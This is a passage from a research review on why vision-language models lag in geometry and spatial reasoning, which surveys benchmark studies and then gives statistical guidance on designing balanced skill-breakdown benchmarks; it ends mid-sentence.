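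In another problem, semicircles lie along the sides of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The model solved it from the text, but from the image it assumed each semicircle's diameter was the whole side, although the semicircles are visibly shorter, and got 3,249 instead of 873. In a third problem, it missed the tick marks that show two lengths are equal.

Ye and colleagues used these differences to train the model, using the version of each problem it did best on to guide its training on the others. The share of problems the model could solve in both versions rose from 42.5% to 60.7%, compared with 53.6% for standard reinforcement learning. This suggests that many of the failures happened because the model didn't use an ability it already had.

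Text had a clearer advantage in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), where Qwen3 models given matched versions of mathematics problems did best on the text-only ones. Whether images lower accuracy therefore depends on the problems as well as the model. Models may handle the images in ODA-Data relatively well because they are clean, computer-drawn diagrams.

### Very simple figures

If models are weak at reading figures, they should struggle even with questions that need almost no reasoning. *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (Chae, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides the reading of school geometry diagrams into 36 basic skills, such as telling whether two lines are parallel or whether a line touches a circle at one point. Its 13,188 questions should be trivial for adults, and the researchers themselves got 99% right on a sample of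 the computer-generated ones.

| Questions | GPT-4o | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| Generated in textbook style | 55% | 62% | 72% |
| Generated, then restyled | 43% | 50% | 64% |

For the restyled questions, an image generator gave similar computer-drawn figures new textures and styles while keeping their outlines. These models lost 8 to 12 points, so they partly depend on the figure looking like a textbook diagram, as Vision-R1 did in MathLens. Most models read letters and recognised shapes well, but were poor at tangency, parallel lines and angles. Math-LLaVA, which was trained specially on mathematics problems with images, did no better than general models of similar size.

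OpenAI's o3 does much worse here than on the MathLens probes, where it scored at least 93%. The probes have only two options, and they test facts that a formal solution uses, many of them marked on the diagram with a number or a symbol. Chae and colleagues include questions that depend on judging the drawing itself. A model can therefore pass the MathLens perception test and still have poor geometric vision in a broader sense.

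*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) is a less reliable test of the same idea. It has 2,500 short problems of 25 kinds, such as whether three points lie on a line or which of two triangles is larger. Each problem comes as text with coordinates, as a picture of the points alone, and as a picture of the complete figure. Models must answer immediately, and a reply that includes any reasoning is marked wrong even if the answer is right. On the multiple-choice questions, the best commercial model got about 65% and the best open vision-language model about 55%. People got about 74.5% with the pictures of points.

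Only some of the problems are trivial, although Abdullaeva and colleagues describe them that way. Others require finding the centre of the circle inside a triangle, or an exact area. People, who also had only the points to work from, got none of the line intersections or segment lengths right to within half a grid square. Because the models were not allowed to show their working, a low score may also reflect poor mental arithmetic or a badly formatted reply. The results table contains at least one mistake, since a text-only model and a vision-language model have identical scores in all 13 columns.

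When given the complete figure instead of just the points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 51% to 100% on whether three points lie on a line, and from 43% to 99% on whether a triangle fits in a semicircle. It could recognize a relation shown in the figure, but had trouble when it had to infer the missing lines. On parallel and perpendicular lines, also a weak point for the models of Chae and colleagues, the average across models was close to 50% in all three formats, about what guessing would give. The image encoder may not be the cause, because a simple classifier reading a frozen encoder's output got about 93% on eight yes-or-no tasks with complete figures.

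### Pictures of everyday things

Recent models still misread simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* has no matched text versions, but Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read a failed response from each model on each item that model got wrong and choose the main cause. Claude attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, including 31% in which the model misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% in which it miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling, attributed 72% to visual perception, and agreed with Claude on the exact cause in 84% of cases.

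The 73% is not an estimate of how often vision causes errors in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose items that earlier models had failed, and 58% of the items have images. The two weakest of the 18 models also produced a third of the wrong answers. Labelling errors afterwards is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Nobody tested whether the models would have solved the same items from a description, so some of the perception errors could be integration failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions designed to be easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses in perception.

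Kelly and colleagues have better evidence on whether more reasoning helps, since they ran the same models on the same items at different settings. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The pattern was the same on average across all 18 models. Chae and colleagues found that telling models to reason step by step did not help with most of the 36 basic skills and made some worse.

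This seems to conflict with the idea that self-correction improves perception in MathLens. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps when the facts in a figure constrain each other. A model that misreads one angle of a triangle may correct the error because the three angles must add up to 180 degrees. But if it misses a coffee mug when counting objects, nothing else in the picture contradicts the count.

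### Do text-only failures show weak geometry?

A model that fails a geometry problem given as text can't have misread a figure. In MathLens, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking turned on fails 16% of problems when they are given as text, and o3 fails 26%. These models would therefore still fail some problems even if they read every diagram perfectly, assuming they reason no better from a diagram than from text.

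That condition may not hold, because replacing a diagram with a description also removes the help that a picture gives. People usually draw a sketch when they get a geometry problem in words. The four-point problem shows that a model can miss an idea in the text version that it finds in the diagram, and the base version of GLM-4.1V-9B solved more MathLens problems from diagrams (44.7%) than from text (40.0%). Some text-only failures may therefore come from trouble picturing the figure, a spatial weakness, rather than from a lack of theorems or logic.

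These failures also don't show that models reason worse in geometry than in algebra, because MathLens has no algebra problems. The olympiad results are more useful for that comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2, which received only text, had about the same gap between algebra and geometry as GPT-5, which received the figures. A large gap can therefore arise without any misreading of figures, whatever its cause.

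## Why do geometric and spatial skills lag, and what has training changed?

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for weak geometric and spatial skills. The image encoder may lose spatial detail, or the language model may fail to use the detail it receives. Captions in the training data may include too little information about position. Models may depend on recognising objects, and reasoning in words may work poorly for spatial problems. All five could be partly true, but the evidence is strongest that the language model fails to use detail it receives. Training on spatial questions has raised spatial scores a lot, mostly on tests that resemble the training data. When one team trained a model on mathematics in general, geometry improved least.

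### Does the encoder lose spatial detail?

Developers usually train image encoders to recognise objects or to match pictures with captions. A cup is labelled a cup whichever way its handle points, so this training may cause an encoder to discard orientation and exact position.

In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) tested eight vision models with no language model attached. They used an odd-one-out test that psychologists had designed for people without schooling. Each question has six pictures, five of which share a geometric property, such as containing parallel lines. They compared each model's internal representations of the six pictures and took the least similar one as its answer. Guessing would get 17% right.

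The best model, DINOv2, got 49%. CLIP, whose encoder many vision-language models use, got 38% in its better version, as did American children aged three to six. Adults got 85%. The models did best on Euclidean geometry and worst on symmetrical figures and on transformations such as rotation. No model got more than a third of the symmetry questions right.

The symmetry result is based on only three of the 43 concepts, and people also find transformations hard. A more basic problem is that the test measures overall similarity, so it can miss information that a language model could learn to extract. For example, an encoder's output could record exactly how a shape is turned but vary more with other features, such as size.

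A language model can also make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced the context in the image representations of three CLIP-based models, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance. But they tested how well the models identified what an image shows, and a language model that can work out that a blurry patch is an ear may still be unable to recover an exact angle.

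### Detail that never reaches the answer

In an influential experiment, two small models did poorly on simple visual tasks although their encoders had captured the necessary detail. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks such as counting how often two lines cross. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output, a method called linear probing, got over 99% right both on line crossings and on whether two circles overlap. The complete models got 33% and 38% on line crossings, where guessing gets 33%, and 73% and 84% on the circles. The classifier did equally well on the connector's output, so the detail reaches the language model.

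The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on thousands of images of exactly these tasks. A classifier trained only on widely spaced circles did badly on close ones. The encoder's output contained the information, but a model without the right training could fail to extract it.

Another result from the same study avoids this problem. The smallest and largest versions of LLaVA-OneVision have the same type of encoder, but the largest was much better at naming the letter circled in red in a word. The smallest model's errors therefore can't all come from the encoder.

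Later studies looked for where in the language model the detail is lost. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well a model's internal representations separate the objects in an image. The separation improves over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. The drop may be harmless if the model has already copied what it needs for the answer.

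Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. On 83 items where this barely changed the output of Qwen3-VL-8B, classifiers using the encoders of six models could tell blurred from clean pictures 72% to 79% of the time. The models' answers changed on only 2% to 11% of these items.

Those percentages overstate the problem. The classifier would score 50% by guessing, and at least one model was known to ignore the blur on each item. An answer that stays the same after blurring can also be correct. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 15% on the items where blurring had the least effect and 25% on those where it had the most.

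In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) ran a more careful test, in which a model sees two pictures and has to find which of four shapes in the second matches a marked shape in the first. With random squiggles, where the right answer is an exact copy, Qwen3-VL-8B got 41%. Comparing its internal representations at the correct locations gave 100%, but that method was given those locations and only had to match identical pixels. A fairer classifier, which used only the position where the model produces its answer, got 64%. Most of the gap between this classifier and the model's own answers remained after correcting for any preference for particular answer letters.

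The model lost information earlier when it had to match corresponding points on two different objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two cats. Its representations of the image contained useful information about the match, but the position where it produces its answer contained no more of that information than the answer itself did.

Zhang also found that a classifier can detect information that the model isn't using. Removing or amplifying the signal the classifier found changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The main weakness of probing studies is that finding a fact inside a model doesn't show that the fact could have affected its answer.

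Retraining gave stronger evidence that the failures came largely from how the language model used the encoder's output. Zhang trained only a few attention heads (the components that let one part of the input draw on another), which contain 0.02% of the model's parameters. The encoder didn't change, yet accuracy on matching points between objects rose by 25 to 28 percentage points, and accuracy also improved on other matching tests. It is less clear how much this explains failures in school geometry, where a problem usually has only one figure.

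### Do captions teach position?

A caption might mention a dog on a beach, but it rarely gives the dog's distance from the water. Training on such captions does little to make a model represent exact positions. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues add that even people find it hard to describe the exact size and position of a shape.

Wang and Varma's results for vision models fit this explanation. DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without captions, did best, while ALIGN, trained on 700 million captioned images, did worst, at 24%. However, the models also differ in design and training images, and DINOv2's lead over the better CLIP model is only about five questions.

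Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, ran a better-controlled experiment on what models learn from images. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text, giving one model in each pair the accompanying images and the other blank placeholders. They then tested both on spatial problems written entirely in words. In the largest pair, training with images helped most consistently with locating things, navigation and planning, and less consistently with spatial relations and geometry.

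So ordinary images with their usual text teach some spatial skills, though geometry seems to benefit less. The experiment doesn't show whether captions are the reason for this difference, because the text was the same throughout. To test that, researchers would have to train two models on the same images and state exact positions in only one set of captions.

### Shapes without names

A model may seem to understand shapes when it is only recognising familiar objects. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found an example when they asked models to count overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo. When there were more than five circles and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted, it answered "5" 99.7% of the time.

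*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more systematically. The researchers showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Material | Rotation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180° or 270° | 99.5% | 92.7% |
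| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180° or 270° | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Printed English letters | 10° to 90° | 74.3% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognisable content, because scores fall from photographs to sketches to written characters. The results for letters don't fit this conclusion well, since both models did worse on handwritten English than on the characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, and GPT-5.2 did no better on printed English. The rotations also differed between objects and characters, and in photographs a model can reject most false pairs just by detecting that they show different things.

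Some of the errors came from a tendency to answer "no". Without examples, GPT-5.2 recognised only 34% of the true rotations in the Malayalam script. After seeing one matching and one non-matching pair, it recognised 85%, with almost no increase in false matches, so it must already have been able to compare most of these shapes. The same examples didn't help Gemini.

A test that varied character size gives better support for the idea that familiarity matters. All six models scored at least 95% when matching English letters of different sizes, but only 74% to 83% on the 50 scripts. But some of the unfamiliar characters may look more alike when they are small.

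*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that models match shapes by comparing their names. Models did better on shapes with names than on shapes without them, although their internal representations contained enough information to match both. In Zhaoning Zhang's experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B also scored higher on nameable shapes (63%) than on squiggles (41%), but the gap between the classifier and the model's answers was almost the same for both. Names make the task easier, but their absence doesn't explain why the model fails to use what it has detected.

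### Does reasoning in words hurt?

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It works well for algebra, where each line follows from the one before. In a spatial problem, the model may have to describe a shape in words, and any mistake in the description carries over into later steps.

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect ranged from a loss of almost 8 points on one benchmark's 3D questions to a gain of almost 2 points on another.

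The researchers also tested eight models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by training it to reason. Seven scored below the original model's 62.7%, two of them by less than 0.2 points. But when the original model also had to reason before answering, it scored 59.7%, and six of the eight did better than that.

Kancheti and colleagues got a clearer idea of what goes wrong by replacing every picture with a plain grey image and adding the option "Cannot determine from the image", which became the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when answering directly, but only 43% when reasoning first. The eight reasoning models chose it between 6% and 48% of the time. One of them, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, invented coordinates for both.

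Stronger models hardly lose any accuracy by reasoning first:

| Model | Reasoning first | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 60.6% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 can reason internally even when not instructed to, so its two scores may reflect similar amounts of reasoning. The study's OpenAI models also wrote much shorter explanations. GPT-5-mini averaged about 350 characters, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that shorter explanations leave less room for invented detail.

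Newer evidence also suggests that reasoning doesn't harm the strongest models, though it may not help them much with pictures. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon improved a little on vision tasks but far more on mathematical and algorithmic ones. Spatial skills can therefore fall behind without getting worse, because other skills gain much more from reasoning.

### Mathematics training helped geometry least

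MathBook-7B is the best available example of how mathematics training affects different skills, because Qiao and colleagues published scores by domain for both it and its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first trained the model on 1,000 worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 9,800 problems. The number of extra problems in the table comes from the item counts inferred earlier.

| Domain | Before | After | Gain in points | Extra problems solved | Reduction in failures |
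|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental skills | 44.1% | 57.4% | 13.3 | 9 of 68 | 24% |
| Probability and statistics | 58.5% | 67.9% | 9.4 | 10 of 106 | 23% |
| Algebra | 60.2% | 63.3% | 3.1 | 8 of 256 | 8% |
| Geometry | 38.8% | 40.5% | 1.7 | 10 of 570 | 3% |

Geometry improved least, although it had the most room for improvement. The model solved about the same number of extra problems in every domain, even though the test has more than eight times as many geometry problems as fundamental-skills problems.

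If we treat the before and after scores as separate tests, the gains have 95% margins of error of about 17 points either way for fundamental skills and 6 for geometry, though a paired test would narrow them. The geometry gain could easily be zero, but it could also be several points.

The gain may have been small because the model didn't get enough practice in geometry, as the training problems covered all 491 knowledge points, from primary school to university. A shortage of good diagrams is an unlikely reason. Qiao and colleagues made all the training figures in GeoGebra, and experts revised or redrew nearly all the drafts. Some questions came with several different figures, and some figures had extra lines to make them harder to read.

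Training focused on geometry can have larger effects. It did for LLaVA-1.5 13B in Cai and colleagues' experiment, although that was a weaker model on an easier test.

### Do gains from spatial training carry over?

Zhao and colleagues built SpatialMind by training Qwen3.5-4B on a large collection of spatial questions and adding VGGT, a second encoder for the three-dimensional structure of scenes. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same questions without VGGT, so we can see how much the training data contributed. The table shows the average score and selected task scores on VSI-Bench, the indoor-video test.

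| Task | Qwen3.5-4B | With spatial training | SpatialMind-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction | 50.3 | 79.7 | 91.8 |
| Absolute distance | 35.6 | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| Room size | 51.4 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| Object size | 60.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Route planning | 30.9 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 50.1 | 66.5 | 71.5 |

About three-quarters of the average gain came from the training data alone. The second encoder helped a lot with direction and distance, but not with object size. Route planning remained the weakest task.

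The model also improved on five other spatial tests, but not all of these gains show that it can apply its skills to new kinds of problem. SpatialMind-5B scored 94.6 on MindCube, up from 48.7 for the original Qwen3.5-4B, but its training data included MindCube questions. This overlap can make a large difference. A version of another model, SpatialStack-5B, trained on SpatialMind's data scored 94.5 on MindCube, compared with 41.5 for the original, but gained only 2.5 points on VSI-Bench.

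The gain on BLINK, a test of visual perception, is also hard to interpret. Spatial training raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 29.5 to 57.9, but the starting score was oddly low. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 48.9, though Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 33.9. Before that training, the model may have lost marks because of how it formatted its answers. Adding the second encoder didn't help on this test. SpatialMind-5B, which has it, scored 54.3, less than the plain model with the same training.

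Other spatially trained models have also had mixed results. Two of the eight reasoning models that Kancheti and colleagues tested, ViGoRL and TreeVGR, were trained specifically for spatial reasoning, but both scored lower on average than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ViGoRL gained 4 points on MindCube but lost 8 on *OmniSpatial*. TreeVGR gained 9 points on MindCube but lost almost 9 on the 3D questions in another benchmark. This fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that training on one type of spatial puzzle mainly improves that type.

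None of these spatial-training studies reports a separate score for school geometry, so it is unclear whether learning to judge distances in a room helps a model apply a theorem about circles.

### Which explanations does training support?

The training results most strongly support the idea that language models leave visual detail unused. Zhaoning Zhang improved matching by changing only a few attention heads, without giving the model a better encoder. In MathLens, training on text alone also improved some kinds of visual perception.

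SpatialMind's results suggest that models also get too little training on questions about position. But its training data changed several things at once, so the gain from training doesn't show that poor captions caused the original weakness. A model that estimates room sizes better may have learned to judge distance, or only the typical size of a bedroom. It may also have become better at giving answers in the expected form.

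SpatialMind's second encoder raised its VSI-Bench average by 5 points with the same training data, which is some evidence that ordinary encoders don't supply enough usable spatial detail. However, the second encoder also made the model larger, and it didn't improve the scores on two of the six benchmarks.

Training results also suggest that models can learn to compare shapes without naming them. In *VLMs Need Words*, models trained directly to match shapes did better than models that had learned the shapes' names, even though their internal representations were less like those of named objects. The dependence on names therefore seems to be a learned tendency that training can change.

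The evidence on reasoning in words is more indirect. As noted earlier, the later reasoning model Step R1-V-Mini improved on GPT-4o's MATH-Vision accuracy far more for angles than for descriptive geometry. We would expect this if written reasoning helps more with calculation than with picturing solids, but the two models come from different developers and also differ in many other ways.

MathBook-7B's small geometry gain fits almost any of these explanations. The model may still misread figures, fail to use what it reads, or need more practice with geometry. Testing MathBook-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text and diagram versions of the same problems, as in MathLens, would help show which explanation is right.

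## How should a skill breakdown be built?

In benchmarks like M3Kang, geometry questions usually have figures and algebra questions usually don't, so the results can't fully separate trouble with geometry from trouble with figures. A team building a new test can avoid this by deciding what to compare before it writes any questions. Suppose the team wants to compare models' accuracy in algebra, geometry, probability and basic number skills, using secondary-school problems.

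### The claim and the grid

The team first writes down a claim specific enough to test, for example that a model is less accurate in geometry than in algebra when the problems in both are equally hard for students and equally likely to include figures. "Models are bad at geometry" is too vague. The team also has to say what counts as geometry (here plane, solid, coordinate and transformation problems, but no proofs) and how small a gap it wants to detect (here 10 points). Many benchmark designers skip this step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 22% didn't define what they measured. Nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested.

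The claim a breakdown is meant to support determines which skills, formats and difficulty levels it must cover. With four skills, two formats (with and without a figure) and three difficulty levels, it has 24 cells, and every cell needs items. Without a plan, difficulty tends to vary with format. In *UNICBench* (2026), a counting benchmark, most image questions only require counting what is visible, while text questions more often need several steps of reasoning. Comparing the two formats would therefore also mean comparing easier questions with harder ones.

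The cells that existing collections leave nearly empty, such as algebra with figures, take some invention but are not hard to fill:

| Skill | Text-only item | Item with a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Three equal boxes and a 2 kg weight balance a 14 kg weight. How heavy is one box? | A drawing of the scales. How heavy is one box? |
| Geometry | A right triangle has legs of 6 cm and 8 cm. How long is its longest side? | The triangle, with both legs labelled. How long is the longest side? |
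| Probability | A spinner has eight equal sectors, three of them red. What is the chance of red? | A picture of the spinner. What is the chance of red? |
| Basic number skills | Apples cost 40 cents and pears 65. What do three apples and two pears cost? | A picture of the price tags. What do three apples and two pears cost? |

### How many items?

The sample-size calculator from Select Statistics uses this formula for the number of items per skill:

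n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's true accuracies in the two skills. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For accuracies of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 384 items per skill. MRC CBU's published table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* gives 389, presumably from a slightly different formula. For 90% and 80%, the table gives only 201. The team can't know how accurate future models will be, so it should plan for about 390.

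Whether 390 items are enough depends on the claim. If all the items are separate problems, detecting a 10-point difference requires:

| What the test should detect | Items per skill | Items per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap between algebra and geometry overall | 390 | 65 | 1,560 |
| The same gap, separately with and without figures | 780 | 130 | 3,120 |
| A larger loss from figures in geometry than in algebra | 1,560 | 260 | 6,240 |
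| A gap between algebra and geometry in every cell | 2,340 | 390 | 9,360 |

The loss from figures is expensive to compare because the calculation combines four scores, each based on half of a skill's items.

These numbers are for a team that has named algebra versus geometry as its main comparison. To test all six pairs of skills with a Bonferroni correction, the team would need about 590 items per skill instead of 390.

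Asking each question several times reduces the number of items needed, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this reduction. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0% to 100%, about 160 items per skill with ten answers each would give the same precision as 390 items with one answer each. The reduction is smaller for a model that nearly always gives the same answer to the same question.

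### Two versions of every problem

Comparing scores on questions with figures to scores on different, text-only questions can be misleading. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports results on 561 text-only questions and 136 with figures. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 24 points higher on the questions with figures than on the text-only ones. After fine-tuning, and with reference documents to consult, it scored 14 points lower on them.

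The team should therefore write each problem twice, working from a single list of facts as in MathLens.

A model that solves one version of a problem will often solve the other, so two versions provide less information than two separate problems. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the team needs about 585 items per skill to detect a 10-point gap, instead of 390. It can round this up to 600, or 300 problems per skill in two versions each. The full set would then have 2,400 items from 1,200 problems, with 100 items per cell.

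In return, the pairs make the effect of figures easier to measure. With 300 problems per skill, the test could detect the difference if figures lowered the model's score by about 11 points more in geometry than in algebra. With the same number of items but separate problems in the two formats, the difference would have to be about 16 points to be detected.

Some problems have no fair text version. A written description of four flat patterns that might fold into a cube would be long and would solve part of the problem for the model. Such problems belong in a separate set with its own score. Even when a problem has matched text and image versions, the format can change how a model works on it. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter answers, often skipping the calculation, when the same text came as an image. The team should record reply length in both formats so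 that readers can see whether the model reasoned less about the figures or misread them.

### Labels and agreement

Two people label every problem independently, without seeing any model's results. If they agree on 1,080 of the 1,200 problems, the raw agreement is 90%, but some of that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

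With four equally common skills, chance agreement is 25%, so κ = (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.87. The team should also report which skills the raters confused. If most of the 120 disagreements are between algebra and geometry, they directly affect the main comparison. The simplest fix is to move those problems to a "mixed" category and write replacements.

Labelling whole benchmarks instead of single items is quicker but cruder. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) groups 18 existing benchmarks into seven skill categories. Commercial models had their highest average score in "Spatial Understanding", at 67.7%, and their lowest in "Visual Logic", at 29.5%. But the spatial category contains only two benchmarks, and one of them, CountBench, tests counting, so the high score is weak evidence that models can picture how an object looks after a turn.

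### Questions that don't need the picture

The team then gives models the figure versions of the items with the figures removed. Any item they still solve may be testing something other than reading a figure. Yuan and colleagues ran this check on 23,250 items, with five models answering each item eight times. They removed the items that the models answered correctly more than half the time on average (more than 80% for yes-or-no questions), or 40.7% of the total.

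Lucky guesses can trigger such a rule. If each of five models picks one of four options at random and sticks to it, at least three will be right on about 10% of items. Items that ask for a number largely avoid this problem.

Testing a model without images shows only what it can already guess. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, also looked for patterns that a model could learn. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gave them a score for every question from a model that had not trained on it.

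On VSI-Bench, the indoor-video benchmark, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2", and some objects, such as dishwashers, hardly vary in size. On MMMU, the college-level benchmark, training barely raised the score, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Those answers came mostly from general knowledge, so a thorough check needs both methods.

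Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. The score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the benefit of seeing the video grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same share of questions at random left the benefit at 12.4 points, so the increase came from which questions were removed, not from the smaller test.

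The removal also changed the question mix. It took out 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues warn against using the reduced set as a direct replacement. A team with a planned grid should refill each cell after filtering. If it sets aside a figure item, it should also set aside the matching text item.

There is also no single correct list of questions to remove. A second, simpler statistical method removed 1,000 questions, including only 68 of the 200 that the language-model method removed. People can help settle doubtful cases. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks by whether they could be solved from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together.

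*See2Think* (2026) removes an item if a model can solve it from the question and a written description of the image. This common filter suits a benchmark of problems that are hard to describe, but it would be a mistake here because it would remove the matched problems, which are meant to be solvable in words.

### Scores from people

Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people. In this design, human scores also set the difficulty levels. The team can't use the models' own scores for that, because matching algebra and geometry problems by how often models solve them would remove the gap it wants to measure. Asking a model to estimate difficulty is also unreliable. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) compared such estimates with student results from Brazil's national school exam and found them less accurate for questions with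 visual material.

With ten students per item, the team needs 24,000 answers, or 600 students answering 40 items each. No student should see both versions of a problem. Ten answers are too few to measure a single item's difficulty precisely, since the margin can be about 30 points either way, but ten per item give a fairly good average for a cell of 100 items. The team can then swap problems until the medium geometry cells are about as hard for students as the medium algebra cells.

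This matches problems by how hard these students find them. If the students have been taught less geometry than algebra, the matched geometry problems will be simpler, and a model's geometry score will look better than it would if other students had been used for the matching.

### Running the test and publishing the results

Every skill should have the same answer format, token limit and grading method. Yuan and colleagues used one prompt, one program for extracting answers and a limit of 16,384 tokens throughout. Even with a shared limit, the team building the breakdown should report how many replies hit it in each cell. If some items have to be multiple-choice, the team should spread the right answers evenly over the options, as in *VisioMath* (2025), where each letter is correct 24% to 26% of the time.

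A single grading program can still affect some skills' scores more than others. For example, it might reject 0.375 when the answer key has 3/8, which would mostly affect probability. Checking the items that every model fails is an easy way to find such faults. In the collection that Yuan and colleagues started from, 12 models all failed the same 695 items, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of these were defective.

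Image layout may also affect scores. In *PolyComp*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.0% on block puzzles shown as one combined picture and 53.3% on the same puzzles shown as several separate pictures. The difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to use the same layout for every skill.

Finally, the team publishes the number of items, the score and the interval for each cell, together with every model's answer to every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a common format that records the original item, the exact prompt, and the model's settings, response and score. Its collection, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses. Anyone can use such data to regroup the items by other skills or run a paired test. *evalci* (2026) is a free program that calculates intervals and corrected comparisons from a table of item results. Its paper reanalyses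 a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

Publishing the items also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private. If a model does much better on the public items than on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

### Trade-offs

A balanced grid doesn't have the same mix of problems as a real exam. Suppose a model gets 75% of text-only algebra problems and 60% of those with figures, while in geometry it gets 70% of text-only problems and 50% of those with figures. On the balanced test it scores 67.5% in algebra and 60% in geometry, a gap of 7.5 points. With M3Kang's mix, where 13% of algebra problems and 85% of geometry problems have figures, it would score about 73% in algebra and 53% in geometry, a gap of 20 points. Both gaps are useful,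 as explained earlier, and the team can calculate both from the balanced grid and publish them.

Dividing skills more finely also makes each score less precise. If geometry were split into four equal branches, each would have 150 items and a margin of about 10 points either way. The team could then detect that solid geometry is 25 points below the rest, but could not rank the branches. With nine branches, the margin would be almost 15 points. The team still needs to choose the mix of branches deliberately, because that mix greatly affected geometry scores on MATH-Vision.

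Dropping items that current models find easy can hide differences between skills. Yuan and colleagues removed those on which 12 models averaged over 90%, which helps to separate strong models. But suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 algebra problems and 20 of 100 geometry problems, and solves the rest half the time. It scores 80% in algebra and 60% in geometry. If the problems it always solves are removed, it scores 50% in both.

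Selecting items because a particular model fails them can also make the test unusually hard or easy for related models. PolyComp chose most of its puzzles because GPT-5.5 failed them, and acknowledges that this could bias GPT-5.6 Sol's score in either direction. For a skill breakdown, it is better to keep the easy items and add harder ones in every skill as models improve.

### Repairing an unbalanced benchmark

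Few teams have the resources to write 1,200 new problems and recruit 600 students, but reweighting can often improve an existing benchmark. Standardised scores work this way. In M3Kang, each of the 24 algebra problems with a figure has to count as about four problems, and each of the 154 without one as about half a problem, which is why the standardised algebra score is so imprecise.

Regression makes better use of thin cells. A simple version is

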